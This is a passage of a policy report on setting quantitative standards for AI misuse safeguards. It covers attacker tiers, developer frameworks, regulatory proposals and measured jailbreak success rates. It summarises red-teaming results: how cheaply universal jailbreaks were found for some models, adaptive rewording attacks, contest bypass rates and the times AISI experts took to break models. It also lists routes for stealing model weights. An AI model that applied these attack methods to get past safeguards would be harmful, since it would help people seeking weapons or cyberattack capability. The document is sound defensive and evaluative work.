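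A single ladder of tiers cannot represent both skills, because neither the biologist nor the jailbreaker can do everything the other can. A standard could instead use tiers like these:

| Tier | Skill in the harmful field | Skill at jailbreaking | Budget | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual novice | None | None | Up to $1,000 | Several days | 300 |
| Determined novice | Little | Little | Up to $30,000 | One month | 3,000 |
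| Field specialist | High | Little | Up to $10,000 | Six weeks | 4,000 |
| Prompt specialist | Little | High | Up to $10,000 | Six weeks | 40,000 |
| Organised group | High | High | Up to $1 million | Several months | 1 million |
| State programme | Very high | Very high | $10 million to $1 billion | A year or more | No useful limit |

Most of the budgets and times follow RAND's levels. The determined novice's budget follows Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical attacker. It is larger than either specialist's because skill and wealth don't always go together. The attempt counts are rough. They assume that a person typing by hand makes 100 attempts a day, that a specialist with scripts makes 1,000, and that the organised group has ten such specialists working for 100 days. They also ignore bans, which would lower the counts for anyone who cannot easily open new accounts.

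A single per-attempt success rate does not show how often each tier of attacker would succeed, because the tiers make different numbers of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.01% chance of success, about 3% of casual novices, 26% of determined novices and 98% of prompt specialists would succeed at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and specialists also write better prompts, so the gap between the tiers may be wider.

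For biological weapons, a standard would also need to record whether the attacker has a laboratory and materials. A jailbreak provides neither, but a field specialist may have both through an employer. Some specialists may not need a jailbreak, because a developer might approve them for a version of the model with fewer safeguards. A test of refusals and classifiers wouldn't include these specialists.

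### Why state programmes are a special case

Advanced state programmes may gain little from a jailbreak. They already employ specialists, run their own laboratories and have classified knowledge that a commercial model lacks. They may also have capable models of their own, either trained themselves or adapted from published weights with the refusals removed.

States belong in more than one tier because AI might help some more than others. CSIS cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argued in 2025 that AI might lower barriers to nuclear weapons for countries that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants. A country with reactors but few weapons designers might gain more than a novice, who has no reactor, or an established nuclear power, which doesn't need the help. A standard that excludes every state could therefore exclude some of the attackers with the most to gain.

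A state can also steal the model. RAND lists 38 ways to attack a company's model weights, including software flaws, bribery, extortion and placing an agent among the staff. Eight of these are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. As with published weights, the thief can run the model without the company's classifiers, so even a bypass rate of zero on the company's own service would not prevent misuse of a stolen model.

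Amateurs, as well as states, may be able to steal from AI companies. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts rated several attacks that could expose a company's research secrets as feasible even for amateurs, including tricking employees and exploiting badly configured systems. These findings concern research secrets, which are harder to contain than weights, but they suggest that a safeguard standard should be paired with a standard for model security.

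Costs are also a poor guide to what a state can do. RAND cites an estimate that an attack on a web browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that has already built such tools can reuse them at much lower cost. Similarly, a government team that spends a year learning to break AI safeguards could attack the next model cheaply, so a commercial tester's reported price would overstate the state's cost.

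A developer also could not easily test a bypass limit for states. It can hire people who match the lower tiers, but an OC4 operation would take 100 specialists working for a year, and OC5 attackers are assumed to have expertise years ahead of anything public. Expert judgement does not make up for this, because the experts RAND consulted agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers could do than about weaker ones. Many of them also said that the public never learns of most advanced attacks by states.

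Following the nuclear approach, the developer could defend against attackers up to a named level and the government could take on the rest. This division works less well for AI, because a government can defend a power plant with its armed forces, but a foreign agency can reach a commercial model over the internet from abroad. The government would have to help in other ways, for example by sharing intelligence about attacks or helping to protect the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that companies may need government support for some measures at the two highest security levels.

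### What happens when a skilled attacker shares a jailbreak

Attacker tiers could fail to separate novices from prompt specialists if a specialist publishes a jailbreak or sells it to novices. The Common Criteria methodology assumes that people with less expertise can make less use of attack equipment, but notes a similar exception for tools that need little expertise and are free on the internet.

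The jailbreak that took an expert three weeks to find scored 10 points with unlimited access. After someone posted it online, the same jailbreak scored 0, because a novice could copy it in less than a day with no expertise or special equipment.

Smartcard evaluators score the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, compared this method with the general one. Time adds up to 6 points when an attacker is finding the attack but up to 10 when repeating it, so a card scores well if the attack stays slow even for someone who knows how to do it. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic". Jailbreaks scale more easily than attacks on cards, since a thief may have to work on each card physically, while a novice can paste the same prompt into any account. But a developer can usually fix a model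 that runs on its own servers, whereas many smartcards are hard to update.

A novice who copies a published jailbreak can get past the safeguards as well as the specialist who wrote it, but still doesn't know what to ask, which answers are wrong or how to carry out the work. The model can provide some of that knowledge, which is the uplift the safeguards are meant to prevent. In biology, the laboratory trial suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was still an obstacle for people using mid-2025 models. In computer security, where a model can do more of the work itself, a copied jailbreak could take a novice much further. The tiers remain useful, but the distinction between novice and specialist is weaker for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

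Because jailbreaks spread, tests with novices are also misleading if the novices work in isolation. Suppose no novice can find a universal jailbreak alone, but specialists publish a new one at random times, six times a year on average. The chance that at least one appears during a month-long campaign is about 39%. A novice who watches the right forums and acts before the developer fixes the jailbreak would have nearly that chance of getting through. A test in which novices had only their own ideas would give a campaign bypass probability close to zero.

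A standard can account for novices using other people's jailbreaks in two ways. It can let the novices in a test use anything that circulates publicly and spend their budget on jailbreaks that are for sale. It can also require tests by prompt specialists, even when novices are the main concern, because the specialists' successes show what novices might soon be able to copy. Specialist tests would overstate the risk from novices if few specialists share what they find, and it is hard to measure how many do. Sellers have a reason to keep a jailbreak private, since the developer will probably fix it once it is widely known. A privately sold jailbreak may therefore reach fewer novices than a public one but work for longer, and a developer that searches only public forums would miss it.

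## What do current policies and official guidance require?

The main policies and guidance on AI misuse set no maximum bypass rate, either per attempt or per campaign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe the attackers they worry about, but express the level they allow in words such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently". British and American guidance recommends that developers write their own requirements. xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a number in 2025, but it measures something narrower than an attacker's chance of getting help.

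### How the texts compare

Twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. All twelve policies include measures against misuse of a deployed model, and nine set conditions for halting deployment.

The table compares three of these companies' policies with two pieces of official guidance. Anthropic's entry is based on the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8. The guidance is the AI Security Institute's principles and *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised in January 2025.

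| Text | What it counts | Attackers it names | Level it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | Whether users become more likely to cause a catastrophe, and whether they can jailbreak the model reliably | Individuals and small teams; well-resourced teams; teams backed by leading states | Users not "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm |
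| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Risk of severe harm that remains with safeguards in place | Novices with a basic technical background; experts | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3 | Added expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI | People with low to medium resources | Residual risk at "acceptable levels" |
| AI Security Institute, principles | Whether safeguards meet the developer's stated requirement | The developer chooses | The developer chooses |
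| NIST, AI 800-1 draft | Risk of misuse in scenarios the developer identifies | The developer chooses | The developer chooses |

### Anthropic's change of approach

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also committed to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels if it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, but it did not attach a number to "acceptable".

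Anthropic's (2026) public history of the policy includes its non-binding October 2024 plans for the ASL-3 safeguards. The plans had four layers: access controls, classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and rapid repair of jailbreaks. They did not specify how well these measures had to work, so a company could install all four layers and still let misuse through.

Anthropic rewrote the policy because it came to think that catastrophic risk depends on the whole industry. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for everyone. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations on its own, but some of its commitments apply when it is confident that other developers are following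 them too.

The recommendations cover stronger attackers as models become more capable. If a model could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This will probably require evidence that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". If a model could replace the specialists who can design new weapons, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, its safeguards should make even a well-resourced team unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Once a model can automate the work of top research teams, the argument has to cover users backed by top-tier states.

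Unlike most company thresholds, Anthropic's recommendations specify which attackers the safeguards should stop, so a tester knows whom to imitate. However, the word "reliably" leaves room for many successful attempts. A jailbreak that works once in 50 tries is unreliable, but a team that makes 100 independent attempts with it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. "Reliably" is therefore a poor limit for an expert team that needs only one good answer.

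Anthropic's own plans are also less demanding than its recommendations. For known weapons, it will keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation but does not guarantee this, because attackers adapt. For new weapons, it recommends a higher standard than for known ones but plans only protections "at least as strong as" the ASL-3 set, applied to more uses. It does not say that it expects these protections to meet the higher standard.

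The comparison with the initial classifiers comes close to setting a numerical limit. In Anthropic's published test of those classifiers, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, so an inspector could read the promise as a ceiling of 4.4% on the same test. But attackers have learned a great deal since then, and a new classifier could meet that ceiling while doing much worse against current prompts. The inspector could also read the promise as requiring new classifiers to do as well against today's attacks as the first ones did against the attacks of their time. Whether a classifier passes might therefore depend on which reading the inspector chooses.

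Anthropic also aims for its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. That would be a useful improvement, but the goal sets no limit on the jailbreaks they may find.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering work itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well.

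OpenAI's releases show what it treats as sufficient more clearly than its policy does. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the safeguards on GPT-5, which OpenAI deployed as a High model for biology and chemistry. They included refusal training, classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, action against accounts, and safety identifiers for software that connects to the model. An outsider can check that these layers exist but cannot tell from the list how often an attacker gets through all of them.

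Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main paths the company foresees. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats when its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Of the quantities in these policies, expected harm is the easiest to connect to a limit on bypasses, because estimating it requires considering how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage follows. But Google DeepMind does not give a maximum.

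Before deployment, Google DeepMind develops and tests mitigations and reviews the safety case, which it revisits after release. The aim, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, is that "residual risk remains at acceptable levels". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section on risk acceptance criteria, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessments that include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Someone at the company must therefore decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is better than releasing by default, but an outsider would still need to know what level of risk would have led that person to refuse. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, but these too describe model capabilities rather than how well safeguards work.

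All three companies define some of their thresholds relative to a fixed baseline from the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses, as an example, the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps competitors' weakly defended models out of the comparison, but it becomes less realistic each year. The Frontier Model Forum's draft ratings of individual jailbreaks instead use a baseline that moves as models improve, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A company that used both kinds of baseline could find that a model needs heavy safeguards and that a jailbreak of those safeguards scores zero.

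xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, rely much more on quantitative benchmarks than most others do, according to METR. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI set a condition for deployment: the model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. Anyone with the list of queries could check this quickly. But it is an average over queries, so it doesn't show whether an attacker who keeps asking would eventually get an answer.

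### Official guidance

The AI Security Institute recommends that a developer begin by stating the requirement its safeguards must satisfy. The developer can adapt an existing rule, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The institute treats naming the attackers and assumptions as valuable but optional.

The developer then describes the safeguards it plans to use and gathers evidence that they work. The evidence can come from red teams attacking the whole system or one part of it, from existing sets of test prompts, or from automated attacks. The institute wants third parties to gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Next, the developer plans how it will reassess the safeguards as new jailbreaks appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes a justification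 that outsiders can review. The institute also sees value in publishing a redacted version.

How useful the other four steps are depends on the first. Read literally, the cyberattack requirement allows no bypasses, and the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025. A developer that followed that wording could never honestly complete the last step, so in practice the principles leave developers to decide how much failure still counts as "prevent".

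If a developer writes only that its safeguards must prevent help with biological weapons, it could offer a 99% refusal rate on a public set of prompts as evidence, and a reviewer would have little reason to reject it. If the developer instead sets a limit for a novice with a stated budget and a month, the refusal rate is nearly irrelevant, and the reviewer can ask for tests with people at least as capable as the novice and for proof that they had enough time. The developer should also state its assumptions about theft, which the principles do not cover.

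NIST's voluntary draft guidance also lets developers decide how much jailbreak success to tolerate, and it specifies no bypass rate. It calls on developers to identify who might misuse a model and how, estimate the risk, and match their safeguards to it. Its most useful idea for a standard is that developers should consider particular attackers and harmful tasks together.

European and Californian rules also let developers choose the level, but require them to put more in writing. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk that refer to model capabilities and include at least one tier the model has not reached. Tiers can meet all these conditions without mentioning jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similar language in its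 sections on risk tiers and on deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to comply with it. A developer that included a bypass limit would be legally bound by it, which gives a cautious company a reason to leave the limit out. A framework that follows these rules may still be inadequate. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the Code, and warned that it did not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

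### The criticism that the criteria are vague

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria in 2025. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, a stated amount of risk the company is prepared to accept.

These scores measure companies' written policies, so they are weak evidence about how well the safeguards work. A company with a precise policy and poor classifiers could score well. The criticism still matters because a vague policy is almost impossible to break. If a universal jailbreak for biological weapons circulated for three weeks, a company that had promised to "sufficiently minimize" risk could argue that three weeks was short enough, but it could not argue this if it had promised to close such jailbreaks within five days.

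Developers give reasons for avoiding numbers. Microsoft, in a policy quoted by METR, defends qualitative capability thresholds because they allow flexibility while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations and mitigations will be needed. This caution is partly justified, since automated judges make too many mistakes to verify a very low bypass rate. But a company could still state cruder limits, such as the number of expert hours that testers must spend without finding a universal jailbreak.

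The Frontier Model Forum says society has to discuss which trade-offs between a model's risks and benefits are acceptable. Companies have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should live with, but they already make that decision whenever they release a capable model. While the public discussion goes on, a developer could publish the level of risk it currently accepts and its reasons, which would give people something concrete to discuss.

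### Who should set the level

The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a government accountable to Parliament and informed by research to decide how much AI risk is acceptable. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons on November 18, 2026, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, beginning with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee also notes that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

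An American proposal from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. The document names no author or publisher. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would draw up the scale and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Federal examiners working inside the leading companies would check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

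The proposal is based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each company now decides both how dangerous its model is and how much protection is enough. A shared scale would end that, but it would not necessarily limit bypasses. Biosafety levels mostly prescribe equipment and working practices. A similar AI scale might require classifiers, account monitoring and identity checks without stating how well they must perform, in which case a developer with a poor classifier would still comply. The proposal also sorts models by hazard and does not mention attacker tiers, so the agencies would still have to decide whether a model at a given level should withstand a novice or an organised group.

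Congress is considering a different arrangement, in which the government would judge each model separately. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on the developer following its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The bill would go beyond President Trump's executive order of June 2, which set up voluntary government access and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Case-by-case review could use classified knowledge about attackers, but unless the agency published its criteria, developers would not know in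 advance what their safeguards had to achieve.

Anthropic's policy also argues that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, because one company's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Politico reported in October that the company was quietly promoting a draft federal bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such risks to the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

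These figures describe the size of a harm, not how often a safeguard may fail. The reported wording also does not specify how probable the harm must be. A one-in-ten chance of 50 deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance might both be foreseeable, but they would justify very different limits on bypasses. The bill would also set the threshold for government intervention, which could be far above the risk a careful developer should accept. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

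On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he also proposed independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models. Some safety experts and members of Congress objected that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

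Much of the disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. The first, how much harm to tolerate and from which attackers, is political. A government is better placed to make it because it answers to the people who would bear the harm, and its intelligence agencies know more than any company about who is trying to build weapons. The second, which bypass limit would keep harm below that level, is technical. It depends on tests, and both the tests and the attacks change too quickly for legislation. Developers and independent testers could work out the limit, provided that someone other than the developer checks the result.

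Letting governments make the political decision also carries risks, because officials can act arbitrarily or change their minds. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, and the company's draft bill would bar every federal body from suspending a model except through the court process. If a government published how much bypass it tolerates, developers would gain some of the same protection, because the government would find it harder to punish a company that stayed within the limit.

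## How well do present safeguards hold against different attackers?

The best-defended models resist cheap attacks that use publicly known jailbreaks, but attackers can jailbreak other models for under $300. Expert testers still find universal jailbreaks in well-defended models, often within hours, although developers can fix the ones that testers report. Nobody has published a test as strong as the attack a state programme could mount.

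### Low-effort attackers

People who just ask for dangerous help rarely get it, at least on chemical weapons and explosives. Timm and colleagues sent harmful requests to each model ten times without a jailbreak, and every model refused nearly all the requests in those two fields.

The AI Security Leaderboard of July 2026 tests safeguards by imitating an attacker with little money who combines known techniques. It uses 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical content that would be hard to explain innocently, and half openly state a harmful aim. The testers built 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 techniques. Software made 1,000 by combining techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The testers tried each jailbreak on small samples of requests and ran only the promising ones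 on all 72 requests in a domain. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the domain's requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert designs | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
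| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to 77% of the expert's jailbreak designs in at least one domain, so a specialist would hardly have to search for one that works.

The $58 is the total spent on random combinations divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker who needs only one, and who screens candidates cheaply before confirming them, would spend $102 to $206 in each of the four domains where random search broke Grok 4.5. Without screening, the cost would be $719 to $954. A casual novice with $1,000 could afford any of these, but would also need FAR.AI's software or something like it.

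The $14,000 is a lower bound set by the size of the test. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 work, so an attacker drawing at random should expect to need at least 333 tries. The testers multiplied 333 by the cost of each try, so the bound applies only to attackers who search at random. Many working jailbreaks could still exist. If one combination in 1,000 worked, the full set of more than 100 million would contain over 100,000 that work, and a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all 37% of the time. The failure of the expert's 500 designs makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

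Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models, but errors by the automated judge may partly explain this. In the sample that people checked by hand, the judge missed 20 of the 60 biological answers that gave real help. If it missed a third of them throughout, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% cut-off. The misses probably cluster among borderline answers, so a very effective jailbreak might score higher than that. The judge could still detect some universal biological jailbreaks, since the expert's designs included ten for the older Grok 4.3. They included none for Grok 4.5, which suggests real progress in that domain. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break as Grok 4.3, or easier.

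### A floor based on other developers' defences

Timm and colleagues used the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which developers should deploy defences good enough that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They describe it as a floor because several frontier developers already run the necessary defences and have described them publicly. A model that fails the standard therefore has weaker safeguards than competitors have shown to be possible, though one that meets it may still be insecure.

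The main advantage of a peer-based floor is that a regulator can tell a developer to match its competitors without first answering the hardest question, which is how many deaths a bypass rate might cause. The developer cannot claim that the defences are impossible or unaffordable, because similar companies are using them. The floor also directs effort to the weakest products, which matters because attackers can switch models. If Fable 5 refuses an attacker who can then break Grok 4.5 for $58, Anthropic's safeguards have mostly delayed that attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make the floor a condition of public contracts, or use it to decide which models to test most.

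However, competitors' practice is weak evidence of whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If every developer had poor safeguards, the floor would be low and they would all pass. The floor also ignores differences in what models can do, so a model that designs experiments would face the same test as one that summarises textbooks, even though it may need a stronger defence. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge how safeguards should strengthen as models become more capable. The floor rises only when the leading developers improve their safeguards, which may happen more slowly than their models become more capable.

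The test also scores only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would meet the standard. A cap on refusals of harmless requests would prevent this.

The weakest-link argument has limits too. All the models in the test run on their developers' machines. Strengthening the weakest safeguards among them would not stop attackers from using models with published weights, so the benefit depends on how much less capable those open models are.

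Failure to meet a peer-based floor can therefore justify rejecting a model, but meeting it is a poor reason for approval. A standard could require models to meet this floor immediately, while regulators work out what bypass rate to tolerate for stronger attackers.

### Automated attackers that adapt

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model for every jailbreak and request would have cost too much. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested them by using an uncensored open-weight model to attack three Anthropic models. The attacker tried to unblock 7,826 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful.

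| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed changes to the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One rewording by the attacker model, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording in response to the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Franco ran a second adaptive attack on the two older models. Together, the adaptive attacks caused about three quarters of the confirmed breaches of Opus 4.8 and 92% of those of Fable 5.

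The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is slightly smaller than it looks in the table, because each of the six fixed attacks on a request counts separately, while a whole adaptive search counts as one attempt. Even if every successful fixed attack had unblocked a different request, fixed attacks would have unblocked only about 1% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. A standard based only on fixed attacks could therefore miss most of the weaknesses that a cheap automated attacker would find.

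The newest model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, did worst. A single rewording was 18 times as likely to succeed against it as against the earlier Fable 5. Part of the difference may come from Franco's use of a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since the newer attacker was about the same size as the old one and did worse on requests about child safety. If one judge out of five is enough to count an attack as successful, Opus 4.8 does worst instead.

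Much of Fable 5's strength against adaptive attacks comes from refusing more often. In the two attack types that all three models faced, it gave some reply to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the adaptive success rates were almost the same, at 9.7% and 10.1%. An empty reply stops an attacker as well as a polite refusal does, so the lower overall success rate is a gain for safety. But a developer could achieve the same gain by making its model answer less often, which might make it less useful to everyone else.

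These percentages are weak evidence of how well safeguards prevent help with weapons. The requests cover ten general categories, from hate speech to fraud, while Anthropic puts its strongest safeguards on a much narrower set of dangers. In the cybersecurity category, repeated rewording succeeded 11.4% of the time against Opus 4.8, but 0.6% against Fable 5 and 1.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco also did not model the filters and monitoring that protect a commercial product, which would lower the rates further.

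The test provides little evidence about persistent attackers, because its main adaptive search stopped after three rounds. About half of the successes against the two Fable models came in the first round, so an attacker who makes little effort can get much of the benefit. A month of searching could still add a lot, since a determined attacker could switch to a new method when the first one stopped working.

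### Public contests

Human attackers can change methods in this way. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI models for prizes, and it tests new models with the attacks they find. Its December 2026 tracker includes several models released after the FAR.AI test.

| Model | Chemical weapons: chance that one attempt succeeds | Biological weapons: chance that one attempt succeeds |
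|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in two older models, because breaking a model once is much easier than unblocking three quarters of a domain. They also show that the newest models still give some help with weapons when skilled people attack them. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards after 24 tries. A real novice would probably need more tries, because the test uses attacks that worked for contest participants. The novice might also lose their account before finishing.

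A quarter of participants in the November contest broke at least one model, and they averaged 133 breaks each, which shows how much skill matters. Attack success rates also varied by model, from 0.3% per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

A large and varied crowd in a contest can find weaknesses that a fixed test misses, but a contest cannot give the campaign bypass probability for a particular tier, because people choose to enter, spend as long as they like, and want prizes rather than weapons. Trials that recruit participants can control these things. However, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that their results change with the choice of participants, the time allowed and the tasks, and that decision-makers often rely on them without clearly understanding where the assumptions stop holding. None of the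 tests described here is the month-long trial that a limit for novices would need.

### Expert teams

The UK's AI Security Institute has the longest public record of expert attacks. In December 2025, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, and needed more than seven hours for the second. That is a large improvement, but the team had still broken every model it had tried.

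The time needed to break a single model's safeguards also varies by type of request. One model took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A standard that reported one time per model would hide the differences between types of request, and one that reported an industry average would hide the differences between developers.

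Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It reflects the speed of one team, which has spent two years learning to break models and works with the developers. Another specialist might take much longer and might also face account bans. Even so, the prompt specialist in the tiers described earlier has six weeks, or about 240 working hours. That person could take 30 times as long as the institute's team and still finish in time, unless the developer noticed and intervened.

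More recent results are similar. The institute developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

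Timm and colleagues later tested GPT-5.5 with their 1,500 fixed attacks and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness by then, or the fixed attacks may have been too simple to find it. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for a model that passes the Minimal Standard. A regulator could find out by having the expert team test the model again after each fix.

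*GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, relays a similar account from OpenAI's own report on GPT-5.6. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. It also says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Automated search at this scale may well have removed many weaknesses, but the institute's results suggest that it does not replace expert testers.

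A successful expert attack shows that a universal jailbreak existed on the day of the test, but not how many others remain or how long the fix will last. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology refusal test change from one day to the next, which it attributes to developers modifying their safeguards. A certificate based on a single test could therefore be out of date within a week, so a standard needs to record the test date and the version tested, and to require a new test when the safeguards change.

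The institute's newest published results, from December 2026, concern capability. UDN's *英「最難」資安測試花5個月打造 OpenAI模型6小時內破解*, an Agence France-Presse story, reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into a simulated company network that had taken five months to design and build, with GPT-6.2 Astra doing so in just over five hours without human help. The institute ran the test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't measure how hard these models are to jailbreak. But their capability raises the stakes of a jailbreak, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards might obtain a system that can carry out the intrusion itself. Six hours of expert work was a modest barrier for GPT-5.5 and would be less adequate for a model like this.

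### State programmes

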